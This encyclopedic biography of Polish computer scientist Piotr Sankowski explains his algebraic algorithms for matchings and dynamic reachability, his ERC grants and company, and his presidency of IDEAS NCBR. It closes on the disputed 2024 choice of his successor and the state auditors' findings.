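# Piotr Sankowski: algorithms researcher and founding head of IDEAS NCBR

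## Education, research on algorithms, grants and company

Piotr Sankowski is a Polish computer scientist who works on graph algorithms, step-by-step methods for answering questions about networks. He is a professor at the University of Warsaw, directs the IDEAS Research Institute, a Polish state institute for artificial intelligence (AI), and sits on the United Nations scientific panel on AI. He became known in theoretical computer science for solving network problems with matrix algebra, and he was the first Pole to win four grants from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual researchers across Europe. From 2021 to 2024 he was president of IDEAS NCBR, a state-owned AI research company, and his replacement led to a public dispute about the purpose of such a company.

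Sankowski received his doctorate in computer science from the University of Warsaw in 2005 with the thesis *Algebraic Graph Algorithms*, supervised by Krzysztof Diks. In 2009 he earned both a habilitation, the Polish post-doctoral degree that qualifies a scholar to lead research and supervise doctorates, and a doctorate in physics from the Polish Academy of Sciences, according to the European Research Council's short biography *Piotr Sankowski*. His physics doctorate was in solid state theory, the study of how atoms and electrons behave in solids. He also held postdoctoral posts at ETH Zurich and Sapienza University of Rome, according to the speaker's biography in IIIT-Delhi's seminar announcement *Parallel and Dynamic Algorithms for PageRank*.

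Sankowski became a professor at the University of Warsaw in about 2010. In 2015 the university's press office said he was 37 and had been a professor for five years, according to the Polish Press Agency's report in Science in Poland, *European Research Council grant for a researcher from the University of Warsaw*. The Polish government's biography from his time at IDEAS NCBR, *Professor Piotr Sankowski* (gov.pl), lists his rank more exactly as associate professor.

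### Matchings and random numbers

A graph is a set of points with links between some of them. A graph with n points can be represented as a matrix, which is a table of numbers, with n rows and n columns. The entry in row i and column j is nonzero if a link joins point i to point j, and zero otherwise. Most of Sankowski's early results come from using this representation to turn questions about graphs into questions about matrices, so that fast methods for multiplying matrices can be applied to them.

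The matching problem shows how this works. A matching is a set of links that share no points, and it is perfect if it covers every point. Take two workers and two jobs. Let a and b stand for worker 1's links to jobs 1 and 2, and c and d for worker 2's links to the same jobs. These form a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), whose determinant, a number calculated from its entries, is ad − bc. The product ad corresponds to worker 1 doing job 1 and worker 2 doing job 2, and bc corresponds to the swap. If a link is missing, its letter is replaced by zero, which makes its product zero. If no perfect matching exists, both products are zero, so the determinant is zero whatever values the remaining letters take.

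The determinant can also be zero when a perfect matching exists. If both workers can do both jobs and every letter equals 1, the determinant is 1 − 1 = 0 although there are two perfect matchings. Choosing the values at random makes this unlikely. With n workers, n jobs and link values drawn at random from 1 to R, the chance of missing a perfect matching is at most n/R, which is one in a million for 1,000 workers and values up to a billion. A non-zero determinant always means that a perfect matching exists. The mathematician William Tutte had found a similar matrix in 1947 for graphs that do not divide into two sides. Each link appears twice in that matrix, with opposite signs.

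László Lovász had turned this into a fast test for whether a perfect matching exists. It was a long-standing open question whether the same technique could also find one. In *Maximum Matchings via Gaussian Elimination* (2004), Mucha and Sankowski showed that it could.

They worked with the inverse of the random matrix, which gives the identity matrix when multiplied by the original. Michael Rabin and Vijay Vazirani had proved that, with high probability, the entry in row j and column i of the inverse is non-zero exactly when the graph still has a perfect matching after points i and j are removed. A link with a non-zero entry is therefore safe to choose. The obvious procedure is to choose such a link, remove its two points, calculate the inverse of the smaller matrix and repeat. Calculating each inverse from scratch is too slow, but Mucha and Sankowski noticed that one step of Gaussian elimination,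 the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, turns the old inverse into the new one. Each step takes about n² operations, so the whole matching takes about n³.

They then postponed the corrections and carried them out in batches by fast matrix multiplication. This reduced the running time to O(n^ω), where O means "at most in proportion to" and ω is the exponent of the best known method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, then just under 2.38. The fastest earlier algorithms needed O(n^2.5) on dense graphs, which have a large share of the possible links. Postponing corrections was enough for workers and jobs but failed in general graphs, so Mucha and Sankowski had to use Lovász's structure theory to cut those graphs into smaller pieces.

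### Reachability in a changing network

A dynamic graph algorithm updates an answer about a network as links are added or removed, without recomputing it from scratch. In *Dynamic transitive closure via dynamic matrix inverse* (2004), Sankowski applied the matrix method to reachability, which is whether a path of one-way links leads from one given point to another. The thesis contains the full argument.

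Let A be the matrix whose entry (i, j) is the value of the link from i to j, or zero if there is no link, and let I be the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Entry (i, j) of A² is the sum of all two-step routes from i to j, each counted as the product of its link values. A³ does the same for three-step routes, and so on. In a network without cycles, route length is limited, so the sum I + A + A² + … has finitely many nonzero terms and equals the inverse of I − A. Entry (i, j) of this inverse therefore adds up all routes from i to j.

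Take three points with a link 1→2 of value 2 and a link 2→3 of value 3.

```
I − A =   1  −2   0         inverse N =   1   2   6
          0   1  −3                       0   1   3
          0   0   1                       0   0   1
```

Entry (1, 3) of the inverse is 2 × 3 = 6, which is not zero, so point 3 is reachable from point 1. Entry (3, 1) is zero, and no route leads from point 3 back to point 1.

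Now delete the link 2→3. A single entry of I − A changes, from −3 to 0, which is a change of d = 3 in row 2 and column 3. The new inverse follows from the old one in one step:

N′(i, j) = N(i, j) − d × N(i, 2) × N(3, j) / (1 + d × N(3, 2))

For entry (1, 3) this gives 6 − 3 × 2 × 1 / (1 + 3 × 0) = 0, so point 3 can no longer be reached from point 1. Entry (1, 2) stays at 2 because the link 1→2 is still there. The formula needs only a few operations for each of the n² entries.

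If a network contains cycles, a traveller can go round them for ever and the sum never ends. Two points that link to each other with values of 1 produce an I − A with determinant zero, which has no inverse. Sankowski's theorem covers such networks. He multiplied the entry (i, j) of the inverse by the determinant of I − A and treated the link values as unknowns. The result is a polynomial, and he proved that it is non-zero exactly when a route leads from i to j. The proof uses the fact that a determinant multiplies out into products, one for each way of arranging the points in cycles. An imaginary link from j back to i closes any route from i to j into a cycle, and the 1s on the diagonal let each remaining point count as a cycle of its own. Every route therefore contributes a term, and no two terms cancel.

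The algorithm then uses random link values for the same purpose as in the matching test. It calculates modulo a prime number to keep the numbers short. It has a small probability of missing a route.

This gave the first algorithm that handles any change in O(n²) steps in the worst case and answers each question in constant time. Camil Demetrescu and Giuseppe Italiano had earlier achieved O(n²), but only as an average over a long series of changes. For changes to single links, Sankowski went below n² by storing recent changes separately and applying them to the inverse in batches. One version takes O(n^1.575) steps per change and O(n^0.575) per question, and another takes O(n^1.495) steps for either.

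Multiplying every link value by a factor u makes it possible to find distances as well. Entry (1, 3) in the example becomes 6u², and the lowest power of u, here 2, is the number of links on the shortest route. Sankowski used this to build the first algorithm for exact distances in unweighted networks with both updates and queries below n², taking O(n^1.932) per update and O(n^1.288) per query. He wrote in the thesis that the result was "only of theoretical importance" and that an existing algorithm with updates of about n² was surely more efficient in practice.

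### What later work has improved

The exponents have since fallen because researchers have found faster ways to multiply rectangular matrices and new ways to maintain the inverse. The faster multiplication speeds up Sankowski's algorithms without any change to them. The current figures are in Karczmarz and Sankowski (2024), *Fully Dynamic Shortest Paths in Sparse Digraphs*, and van den Brand, Kumar and Zhang (2026), *Dynamic Rank, Basis, and Matching*.

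| Problem | Sankowski's original cost per change | Later cost per change |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability between any two points, with fast questions | n^1.575 | n^1.529 |
| Reachability between two fixed points | n^1.495 | n^1.407 |
| Exact distance in an unweighted network | n^1.932 | n^1.704 |
| Size of the largest matching | n^1.495 | n^1.405 |

The May 2026 paper by van den Brand and colleagues gives an algorithm that maintains the size of the largest matching in about |M|^1.405 steps per change, where |M| is that size, so the number of steps no longer depends on how many points the network has. For a network of a million points whose largest matching has 1,000 links, this reduces the steps per change from roughly 270 million to 16,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The paper also shows how to maintain the set of points that a largest matching covers, whereas earlier algorithms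 could track only its size. The work still relies on a reduction that Sankowski published in 2007, from maintaining the rank of a changing matrix (the number of its rows that do not depend on one another) to maintaining its inverse. Because of that reduction, every faster method for maintaining the inverse has also given a faster method for matchings.

Unproven conjectures partly limit how much further the exponents can fall. *Popular conjectures imply strong lower bounds for dynamic problems* (Abboud and Vassilevska Williams, 2014) showed that an algorithm for reachability or bipartite matching that clearly beat recomputation on dense graphs would yield a fast way to multiply matrices of zeros and ones. The algebra in Sankowski's method is therefore hard to avoid. For exact matching size, van den Brand and colleagues cite a conjecture under which n^1.405 is optimal, and a more widely used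 one under which the bound could still fall to about n^1.372. Both limits apply to graphs whose largest matching is nearly perfect, so an algorithm for small matchings could be faster.

Karczmarz and Sankowski note that the fast multiplication methods used in the algebraic algorithms are considered impractical, and that for distances in sparse networks, where each point has few links, these algorithms are no better than recomputing from scratch. Most networks in real applications are sparse. Their 2024 algorithm for sparse networks does not use algebraic methods. It handles links of any length, uses no random numbers, and takes about m × n^0.8 steps per change in a network with m links.

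An earlier version of that paper, from 2023, also contained an incorrect reachability result for sparse networks. The proof needed all n² entries of a matrix inverse, but the argument provided only m of them. Jan van den Brand found the error. Karczmarz and Sankowski then withdrew the general claim, explained the flaw and kept the part that holds for networks without cycles.

### The four ERC grants

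The European Research Council (ERC) awards grants competitively to individual researchers. Starting Grants go to people two to seven years past the doctorate and Consolidator Grants to those seven to twelve years past it. Both pay for up to five years of research. Only holders of a main ERC grant can apply for a Proof of Concept grant, a much smaller award (at most €150,000 in 2015) for testing whether a result has practical use. Sankowski has two main grants and two Proof of Concept grants, worth roughly €2.8 million in total, with about nine-tenths of that from the main grants.

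| Year | Type | Project | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Starting Grant | PAAL, Practical Approximation Algorithms | €1,000,000 |
| 2015 | Proof of Concept | PAAL-POC, Practical Approximation Algorithms – Proof of Concept | €150,000 |
| 2017 | Consolidator Grant | TUgbOAT, Towards Unification of Algorithmic Tools | €1,510,800 |
| 2023 | Proof of Concept | EXALT, EXplainable ALgorithmic Tools | €150,000 |

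Even so, the count is notable in Poland, where scientists won 14 of some 4,500 large ERC grants between 2007 and 2013, according to Science in Poland. Sankowski's Starting Grant falls within that period.

PAAL was about approximation algorithms, which find good solutions in time rather than perfect ones. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, it aimed to study what makes such algorithms efficient in practice and to build a programming library of them. Sapienza University took part. By 2015 the open library held about 30 algorithms, and in Science in Poland's *Sometimes it's better to look for good solutions rather than ideal ones* Sankowski described uses such as packing parcels, planning delivery rounds, cutting panes of glass with little waste and bidding for online advertisements. The theoretical results in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* include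 new methods for network flows and work on auctions in which the bidders have limited budgets.

The 2015 Proof of Concept grant was meant to bring this work to market, and its commercial outcome was a company, MIM Solutions. The publications listed in CORDIS's *Practical Approximation Algorithms* are academic papers on subjects including searching for similar items in large data sets and how information spreads through networks.

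Many of the best algorithms for a problem such as matching are best only for certain kinds of input, so a programmer has to know which to pick. According to CORDIS's *Towards Unification of Algorithmic Tools*, TUgbOAT aimed to combine such partial solutions into a framework that performs optimally everywhere and can be used without knowing how it works. The final report in CORDIS, for the period to August 2024, describes a series of reductions, which solve one problem by turning it into another, and many separate results, but no single algorithm that meets that aim. One chain of reductions turns a broad class of optimisation problems into standard network flow. In a paper with Adam Karczmarz and Anish Mukherjee, Sankowski also removed a known limit of the matrix method. Their algorithm returns an actual path through a changing network in less than n² time, where older algorithms could only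 confirm that one existed.

EXALT addressed a different obstacle to the use of algorithms. Even when an optimisation program finds the best way to assign tasks to staff, the manager who has to act on it may not be convinced. The plan in CORDIS was for a software library that would offer alternative solutions, identify the most important elements and draw up short decision trees to explain each step. Sankowski led the project at IDEAS NCBR from September 2023 to February 2025, according to IDEAS NCBR's *EXplainable ALgorithmic Tools (EXALT)*, and the company promised to start commercialising the tool if it proved effective.

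The project delivered a library, which *EXALT* (2025) presents as a tool for explaining solutions to the assignment problem. The key results in CORDIS's *EXplainable ALgorithmic Tools* instead concern explaining how a program sorts data into groups. The tests used synthetic data, the choice of algorithm for a real data set was left to a partner, and the report lists commercialisation among the steps still to come. That is a modest result for a grant meant to test practical use, though €150,000 over eighteen months is not enough to develop a finished product.

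### MIM Solutions, conferences and honours

Sankowski set up MIM Solutions during the 2015 Proof of Concept project, according to the University of Warsaw's *Prof. Sankowski and his 3 ERC grants*. The company grew out of his algorithms group and moved from optimisation towards machine learning. It is separate from the university but works closely with it. Land of IT Masters' *MIM Solutions, AI Startup from Poland, among EC Health Advisors* describes the company as the first spin-off of the university's mathematics and informatics faculty. Sankowski is its co-founder and chief science officer.

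Another co-founder, Piotr Wygocki, wrote papers with Sankowski under the 2015 grant. The Org's directory entry *Piotr Wygocki* dates his work at the company from July 2015, the month Sankowski won that grant. The present limited company entered the Polish business register only in February 2023, according to Compabase's *MIM Solutions sp. z o.o*.

MIM Solutions mostly builds custom AI systems for clients in health care, online trade and security. Its best-documented products are for fertility medicine, and ITProfiles' *Should You Work with MIM Solutions?* names two of them, EMBRYOAID and FOLLISCAN. Since 2019, Wygocki has also run MIM Fertility, a separate company that makes software for IVF clinics. None of this work has an obvious origin in the approximation library. The 2015 grant funded the move from university group to company, which then found its market in machine learning. According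 to IDEAS NCBR, the business partner for EXALT was a different firm, Livespace, which wanted algorithms for analysing how salespeople work.

Sankowski co-founded the conference Highlights of Algorithms and chaired the theory track of the European Symposium on Algorithms in 2016. He says on his university page, *Piotr Sankowski*, that he also helped create an interest group that promotes algorithms research in Europe and collects related job offers.

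He is a Fellow of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, and a member of its Warsaw unit, as the European Research Council confirms. His IIIT-Delhi biography also lists two Polish prizes: an award from the National Science Centre, the state agency that funds basic research, and the Crystal Brussels Sprout, which goes to Poles who do well in the European Union's research programmes.

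## How IDEAS NCBR was set up and what it produced

Poland's National Centre for Research and Development (NCBR) is the state agency that funds applied research, which aims at new products, processes or services. Its annual budget was about €1 billion in 2021, according to IDEAS NCBR (2021). It mostly ran fixed-term programmes that funded individual projects by companies and research teams.

By late 2020 the agency had decided that such programmes would not be enough for AI. According to the founding documents, which Poland's Supreme Audit Office (NIK) later reviewed, Polish AI expertise was scattered, specialists were likely to emigrate, and separate projects would not build up knowledge in one place, least of all knowledge of how to work with business. NCBR therefore wanted to create a national leader in commercialisation, or earning money from research results through licences, sales or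 new companies. The agency made a similar case to the public in a release republished by Science|Business, *NCBR launches initiative to spur social change with the help of AI*. It planned to bring more than 200 research and development staff into one company over several years.

NCBR's director emphasised different reasons to the auditors: demand for AI specialists had risen during the pandemic while specialists were leaving the country, Polish firms could not find the people they needed, and the agency expected the teaching of AI to get worse. These reasons favour a centre that trains people and gives them a reason to stay in Poland, rather than a leader in commercialisation, which has to bring something to market.

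The first plan for IDEAS NCBR, which NCBR's director and Council adopted in November 2020, aimed for better-qualified research staff, more research projects and closer cooperation with business. It set five-year targets of at least two licences, five start-ups and 25 documented cases in which the company's work had affected the Polish economy. Only 20% of the research groups were to do basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular use in view.

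### Sankowski's part in the idea

Sankowski had called for a new institution before the company existed. Since 2016 he had been a member of the NCBR Council, which gives opinions on the agency's plans. In an interview with Maciej Chojnowski for a Polish website on AI, he said that Poland had no more AI talent than the much smaller Czech Republic. In his view, the government's draft AI policy lacked long-term vision, and its proposed Virtual Research Institute would change little. He wanted "a new institution that would aim for the sky" and could compete internationally. He also thought the state should set research goals 10 or 20 years ahead, and that advanced work on AI could not ignore usefulness.

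Sankowski was therefore an early advocate who had sat on the Council, but this does not show that he devised the company. In its public accounts, NCBR presents the company as its own plan and names no author. It is unclear whether Sankowski was still on the Council when it approved the plan.

### Why the founding date varies

NCBR founded the company by a deed of 23 December 2020 and counts it as part of its group from that year. Most other accounts give 2021, when the company began to operate. According to NIK, the first president handled only the technical launch. The management board took office on 12 March 2021, according to a shareholder resolution on gov.pl. NCBR set the board's pay above the usual legal scale for state companies because, it said, the job required a rare combination of AI expertise, commercial experience and knowledge of public institutions.

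The company became publicly visible on 28 May 2021, when Polish Science published *National Center for Research and Development creating AI company* (2021). The first two research groups followed in October. The company legally dates from 2020, but Sankowski's presidency and all of the research date from 2021 or later.

### Groups, teams and doctoral students

IDEAS NCBR was a limited company wholly owned by NCBR, which did not expect it to make a profit. Its founding deed defined it as a research organisation under European Union state aid rules. Its main activity had to be non-economic, and any income from passing on knowledge had to go back into that activity. NCBR planned from the start to keep funding it. Under the plan as updated in July 2023, NCBR would provide about PLN 394 million in capital by the end of 2028, and the company was expected to lose PLN 40 million to PLN 81 million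 a year.

A scientific council advised on research policy and the choice of group leaders, according to IDEAS NCBR's *Who are we?*. Its first members included Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford, Aleksander Mądry of MIT, Tim Roughgarden of Columbia and the cryptographer Ran Canetti of Boston University. Sankowski wanted most of the council to come from abroad so that it would judge the work by international standards.

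The scientists worked in research groups and in independent teams. Three groups formed the core:

| Research group | Leader | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent algorithms and data structures | Piotr Sankowski | 2021 |
| Digital currencies and smart contracts | Stefan Dziembowski | 2021 |
| Zero-waste machine learning in computer vision | Tomasz Trzciński | 2022 |

Dziembowski, also a professor at the University of Warsaw, studies cryptography, including how to protect devices from physical attacks, and blockchains, the shared ledgers behind digital currencies. Trzciński's group looked for ways to reduce the computation that image-recognition models need. Its approaches included letting a model answer from part of the available information and letting it keep what it had learned when it was trained further. A fourth group, on computer graphics, existed by 2024. The independent teams mostly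 worked on specific applications, such as robotics, drones, forestry and psychiatric diagnosis.

Counts of these units differ, partly because the company was still adding teams. NIK, using the company's reports, counted four groups and seven independent teams at the end of 2023. Sankowski gave the figures as four groups and 12 teams in Digital First Magazine in June 2024. In an undated interview with Życie Uczelni, the magazine of Lodz University of Technology, he gave a total of 14.

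IDEAS NCBR ran its doctoral programme with 11 doctoral schools at Polish universities and research institutes, which let it support doctoral students without setting up its own university. Its partners included the Jagiellonian University and several technical universities, according to Research in Poland (2022). It also signed an agreement with a consortium of Polish Academy of Sciences institutes led by IPPT PAN, the academy's institute for technological research. Sankowski told Życie Uczelni that half of his 115 scientific staff were doctoral candidates, but he told Digital First Magazine that there were over 40 among more than 100 researchers.

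The programme addressed the low pay of doctoral students. In *Poland is facing challenges in the area of startups*, Sankowski explained to Bartosz Martyka that computer scientists in Poland could earn far more in industry than on a doctoral stipend, often for equally interesting work. He argued that few people would commit to full-time research for a very low salary, and called the education of doctoral students the main weakness that IDEAS NCBR was trying to correct.

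### Research and practical projects

Most of the company's results were academic papers. Its researchers published at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine learning conferences, and at Crypto, a leading cryptography conference.

One result from 2024 is zRA, a cryptographic protocol by Shahriar Ebrahimi and a colleague. It is used for attestation, in which a device proves to someone elsewhere that it is running the correct, unaltered software. Checking such a proof can require contacting an online service or trusting a third party, but according to IDEAS NCBR, zRA requires neither. This could be useful for devices that nobody can inspect in person.

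A second result is the software library from EXALT, Sankowski's project on explainable optimisation.

Other projects had clear users but were still under way. R-GRID, supported by NATO's science programme, aimed to build an AI tool to protect power grids. The forestry team used AI to measure trees and predict how forests would grow, and another team worked on diagnosing autism. The company also helped the Railway Security Guard, which polices Polish railways, introduce AI into its security management. Sankowski told Martyka that several projects had commercial potential and might become subsidiaries. None had been fully deployed by early 2025, and the state auditors later criticised the company and its owner for this.

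In November 2023 the European research network ELLIS opened its first Polish unit at IDEAS NCBR, with Trzciński as director (ELLIS, 2023). The unit's six research areas included interpretable AI and the alignment of language models, which means getting them to behave as people intend. Sankowski said that ELLIS had checked the centre's scientific standards before opening the unit, and that membership allowed the centre to recruit doctoral students across Europe. Six of the centre's researchers were members of the ELLIS Society, according to IDEAS NCBR's *ELLIS Society*.

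The two men assessed Poland's position differently. In Emerging Europe's *The Warsaw AI research hub aiming to bridge the gap*, Trzciński said that the centre's conference papers showed "we are no longer behind the world leaders". Some months later, Sankowski told Martyka that Poland was still on the margins of AI research and had few papers at the best conferences. Sankowski's view is easier to defend, because a few dozen papers can establish a good research centre but do not change a country's rank.

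### Growth, costs and outside income

NIK's figures show how quickly the company grew.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at the end of the year | 25 | 78 | 163 | 135 |
| Operating costs (PLN million) | 2.5 | 10.6 | 29.0 | 35.0 |
| Costs as a share of plan | 56% | 71% | 87% | 83% |
| Loss (PLN million) | 2.6 | 9.9 | 29.0 | 34.9 |

Of the company's 163 people at the end of 2023, 120 worked in the scientific division, the equivalent of about 101 full-time posts. Within three years of its founding, the company had more than half of the 200-plus research staff NCBR had wanted. Its losses are almost as large as its costs because NCBR funded it by adding capital, which does not count as income. By June 2025, NCBR had put in PLN 85 million, or roughly €20 million.

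The expansion stopped in early 2024. On 26 February NCBR relayed a request from the science minister not to start anything new that would cost money. The company took on no new doctoral students that year. It also suspended the recruitment of three group leaders and its preparations for three practical deployments. Costs still rose, probably because the people hired during 2023 were on the payroll for most of the year.

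The 2024 totals for costs, papers and income also include three months under another president. Grzegorz Borowik replaced Sankowski on 1 October, according to IDEAS NCBR, and the fall in staff came after the change.

The company published 12 papers in 2022 and 49 in 2023. It had produced about 130 by the end of 2024, which implies roughly 70 that year. Publications and conferences together reached 64% of the number planned, though output was still rising. The centre doubled its staff in 2023, and new doctoral students usually need a year or more before they publish, so it would have expected many of their papers in 2024 or later.

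IDEAS NCBR had received PLN 7.6 million from outside NCBR by the end of 2024, or 87% of the planned amount. It beat its target for 2024 alone, mainly through grants, but outside income covered only about a tenth of its operating costs over the four years. It did not earn the PLN 3 million that the plan required from licences or from shares in new companies.

IDEAS NCBR submitted 47 applications for outside funding, worth PLN 161.4 million in total, and funders rejected 26. The rejected applications included the largest ones and accounted for 90.5% of the money sought. Two of them, one to the European Union's Horizon Europe programme and one to the Foundation for Polish Science, sought PLN 87 million between them. The 21 applications that were not rejected were worth about PLN 730,000 each on average. IDEAS NCBR could win money for individual projects, but it had not found a second large funder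 to make it less dependent on NCBR.

### What Sankowski said the centre was for

When the first groups started in October 2021, Sankowski said the company stood out by choosing research that would produce algorithms with "a high probability of implementation", which could then be commercialised. Scientists would share in the benefits through copyrights or new companies. He also wanted to take on work that businesses avoided because it might fail, and to support young researchers. A year later he told Alicja Mrugal, in *Doing PhD at R&D Centre*, that IDEAS NCBR did both basic and applied research and paid particular attention to commercialisation.

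By 2024 Sankowski thought the centre would matter most in the long term for training a new generation of innovators, most of whom would work elsewhere. He told Martyka that they might join companies, start their own or replace university lecturers who had gone abroad or into industry. Commercial results would take longer, he said, because the centre was only three years old and had spent its first period organising research. He told Digital First Magazine that innovation could not be planned with strict milestones and that he did not judge researchers mainly by short-term results or the number of their papers.

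In the interview with Martyka, he also argued that the market, not the state, should decide which innovations deserve to survive, and he blamed easy public money for keeping unsuccessful Polish start-ups alive. This is in tension with his defence of a state company that needed time and freedom from milestones. The two positions are compatible if the centre mainly produces trained people, whom employers can judge by hiring them, but harder to reconcile if it mainly produces technology, because a market test then requires something to sell.

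NCBR had moved in the same direction as Sankowski. Its updated July 2023 plan no longer specified how much of the work could be basic research and described IDEAS NCBR as closer to a research institute than to a research and development centre.

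## The dispute over his replacement in 2024

Sankowski's term as president of IDEAS NCBR ended in June 2024, and a vice-president ran the company until the next president took over. Under the company's founding deed, its supervisory board, whose members NCBR appointed, had to choose that president through a formal selection procedure. According to IDEAS NCBR (2024), the board announced the procedure on 19 July and two people applied: Sankowski and Grzegorz Borowik. The board chose Borowik on 25 September, and he took up the post on 1 October. TVP World, the English-language service of Poland's public broadcaster, dates the replacement to June, when Sankowski's term had ended but the board had not yet voted.

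Borowik was a professor at NASK, a state research institute, where he headed the department that applies AI to cybersecurity. The company introduced him as a scientist and entrepreneur with more than a hundred publications. His interests included machine learning, image processing and blockchain, and he had completed a science ministry programme for innovators at the University of California, Berkeley.

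### How the board made its choice

The most detailed account of the selection is in NIK's *Organizacja oraz funkcjonowanie Narodowego Centrum Badań i Rozwoju, a także powołanych spółek* (2026), the state auditors' report on NCBR and its companies. On 9 September the board set its questions for the candidates, which covered their vision for the company and their experience of leading a team and introducing change. It included no question about how a candidate would keep the cooperation of the research leaders and the scientific council. The board's chair later testified that NCBR's director had known the questions and changed them, but had not added this one.

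On 20 September NCBR received a warning that six of the 11 leaders of research groups and teams, and five of the eight members of the scientific council, saw no possibility of working with the company if Sankowski's rival became president. The chair of the supervisory board resigned on 23 September, and the rest of the board voted two days later.

NCBR's rules required the minutes to include an assessment of the candidates, and the chair had wanted each answer scored. NIK found no assessment, scores, reasons or ranking in the minutes, and nobody had recorded the interviews. NCBR's director, Jerzy Małachowski, replied that each board member had scored the candidates individually under agreed criteria and that he saw no irregularity.

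The science ministry defended the choice as the result of a "competitive and transparent qualification procedure", TVP World reported. The procedure was competitive, since the board advertised the post and considered two qualified candidates, but it was not very transparent, because nobody can tell from the minutes why Borowik won. That does not prove the board had a bad reason, but it left the ministry with little to tell the scientists who asked for an explanation.

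### Protests and the promise of a new institute

Sankowski signed an agreement ending his employment on 26 September. He told Polish media that he believed in the centre's mission but that all its team leaders were outraged by the result. He called the situation "bizarre".

ERC grant holders appealed to the government to explain the decision. On 3 October, about 40 winners of science awards and stipends from the weekly *Polityka* supported them in an open letter to the prime minister, Donald Tusk, and the science minister, Dariusz Wieczorek. The signatories, including Ciemerych-Litwinienko, Dragan and Drobniak (2024), came from fields as far from computing as biology, history and architecture. They asked the government to explain and reverse the decision. Most of their letter concerned the National Science Centre, for which they wanted another PLN 300 million in 2025. They saw Sankowski's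 departure as part of a wider neglect of science.

AI researchers and enthusiasts also wrote to the prime minister asking for an explanation. The board of the Sobieski Institute, a Polish think tank, endorsed their letter in *Zarząd IS popiera petycję*.

On 3 October, eight days after the vote, Wieczorek and the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, promised a new AI research institute led by Sankowski. Gawkowski said they were working "to calm the situation". Wieczorek hoped to have the institute running by 1 January 2025. He also said that audits had found NCBR to be working badly, without transparent procedures or clear criteria. He was speaking of the agency in general, but the remark was in tension with his ministry's defence of a selection at one of NCBR's companies.

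The Polish Chamber of Information Technology and Telecommunications (PIIT) welcomed the new institute the next day. In *Stanowisko w sprawie długoterminowej strategii rozwoju kraju oraz transformacji technologicznej kluczowych sektorów* (2024), PIIT's president, Andrzej Dulka, called the promise a constructive solution to a problem that should not have arisen. He linked the case to the removal of Alicja Bachmatiuk from the Łukasiewicz Research Network, a group of state institutes for applied research, and saw both as a move away from appointing people on merit. PIIT represents the kind of firms that might have bought the centre's technology, but Dulka did not complain about the centre's lack of products. He was more worried that unstable management would drive good researchers away.

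### The case for each side

The scientists had a strong case. Sankowski had won four ERC grants in a country that wins few, and had recruited more than a hundred researchers in three years. Most of the research leaders wanted him to stay, and nobody had publicly explained why he should go. Ciemerych-Litwinienko and colleagues called his departure a negative signal to everyone who wanted a scientific career in Poland. This objection was especially serious for IDEAS NCBR, which NCBR had founded partly to stop specialists from leaving the country.

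The ministry could answer that Sankowski had no right to a second term, since his first had expired and he had competed for another and lost. A deputy science minister added that the company had lost PLN 28 million in 2023 and had minimal revenue. NCBR had founded the company to lead the country in commercialisation, and after three years without a licence or a start-up it could reasonably look for a different kind of president. In an audit completed in April 2024, before the selection began, NCBR had found that the company was making slow progress towards stable outside funding and had warned that commercialisation might cost several times what it earned.

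Borowik's own account is brief and concerns what happened afterwards. NIK cites an explanation dated 22 April 2025 from the company's "former president". This must be Borowik, who lost the post the following month. He said the company wanted to continue its research. Because the leaders had asked to end their contracts, it planned to merge groups and teams and was considering replacing the leaders with a small coordinating team of experts. On this account, he was trying to keep the research centre going as its leaders left.

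His management board also changed the company's direction. A December 2024 strategy gave each independent team up to five years to deliver a finished product, and the plan for 2025 called for choosing projects that could be commercialised. NIK noted that the strategy contained no new targets or indicators.

### Whether the centre was meant to earn money

The company was not meant to make a profit. NCBR, its owner, had planned for it to lose at least PLN 40 million a year from 2023 to 2028, so the 2023 loss, which NIK puts at PLN 29 million, was smaller than planned. The deputy minister's figure reflects the cost of the research and is not evidence that Sankowski had managed the company badly.

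A company can produce commercial results, such as licensing its inventions, and still depend on public money. NCBR asked for such results in 2020 but dropped most of the targets in July 2023.

| | 2020 plan, over five years | 2023 plan, to the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | At least 2 | No target for the number |
| New start-ups | At least 5 | No target |
| Joint research groups with industry | At least 2 | No target |
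| Documented effects on the economy | 25 | No target |
| Completed deployments of AI tools | Not among the main indicators | 3 |
| Commercial income | Rising to PLN 3.6 million a year by 2025 | At least PLN 3 million in total |

The PLN 3 million was 0.7% of the PLN 428 million that, by NIK's count, the state planned to invest. The target was worded so loosely that a valuation of unsold shares in new companies might have counted towards it. Only two of the plan's 26 targets, this one and the three deployments, measured commercial results. The company could have met the other 24 without anyone using its research.

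NIK considered this far too little. Four of the five statutory tasks that NCBR had given the company concerned applied research, development work, commercialisation or private investment in science. The auditors added that every Polish university already does basic research, so a company owned by NCBR should offer something different.

Małachowski, who became NCBR's director only in 2024, defended the company. He said that a limited company may serve a scientific or social purpose, and that NCBR had created this one mainly to develop researchers. He wanted it judged by the scientists it trained, its publications and conferences, and its joint projects with business. He also pointed to its non-economic status under European Union state aid rules. NIK replied that, under the same rules, transferring knowledge to business is non-economic if the income goes back into research, so the company's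 status did not prevent it from selling licences. NIK also regarded training as the job of universities.

NIK is right about the founding documents, which make commercialisation a central purpose. Małachowski's description is closer to the centre that NCBR chose to fund from 2023. Sankowski's supporters had made much the same argument against the ministry in 2024.

Sankowski shares some of the responsibility for the change. NCBR's Council approved the 2023 plan after a discussion in which he took part as president. In the announcement of a talk that May, Sankowski (2023), in *IDEAS NCBR*, also put little weight on sales, describing the centre as a meeting place for academia and business that offered researchers good working conditions and mentoring. Even so, NCBR set the targets and paid for the work, and NIK directed its criticism at NCBR. Sankowski did not fail at his job by following a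 plan that the centre's owner had approved, even if the plan required too little.

### Why nothing reached the market

The company had made little commercial progress before anyone restricted its spending. NIK found that by July 2023 the company had granted no licences, founded no start-ups and documented no effects on the economy. It had not finished setting up its first joint research group with industry. Seven of its 119 people worked in the department for commercialisation and project management.

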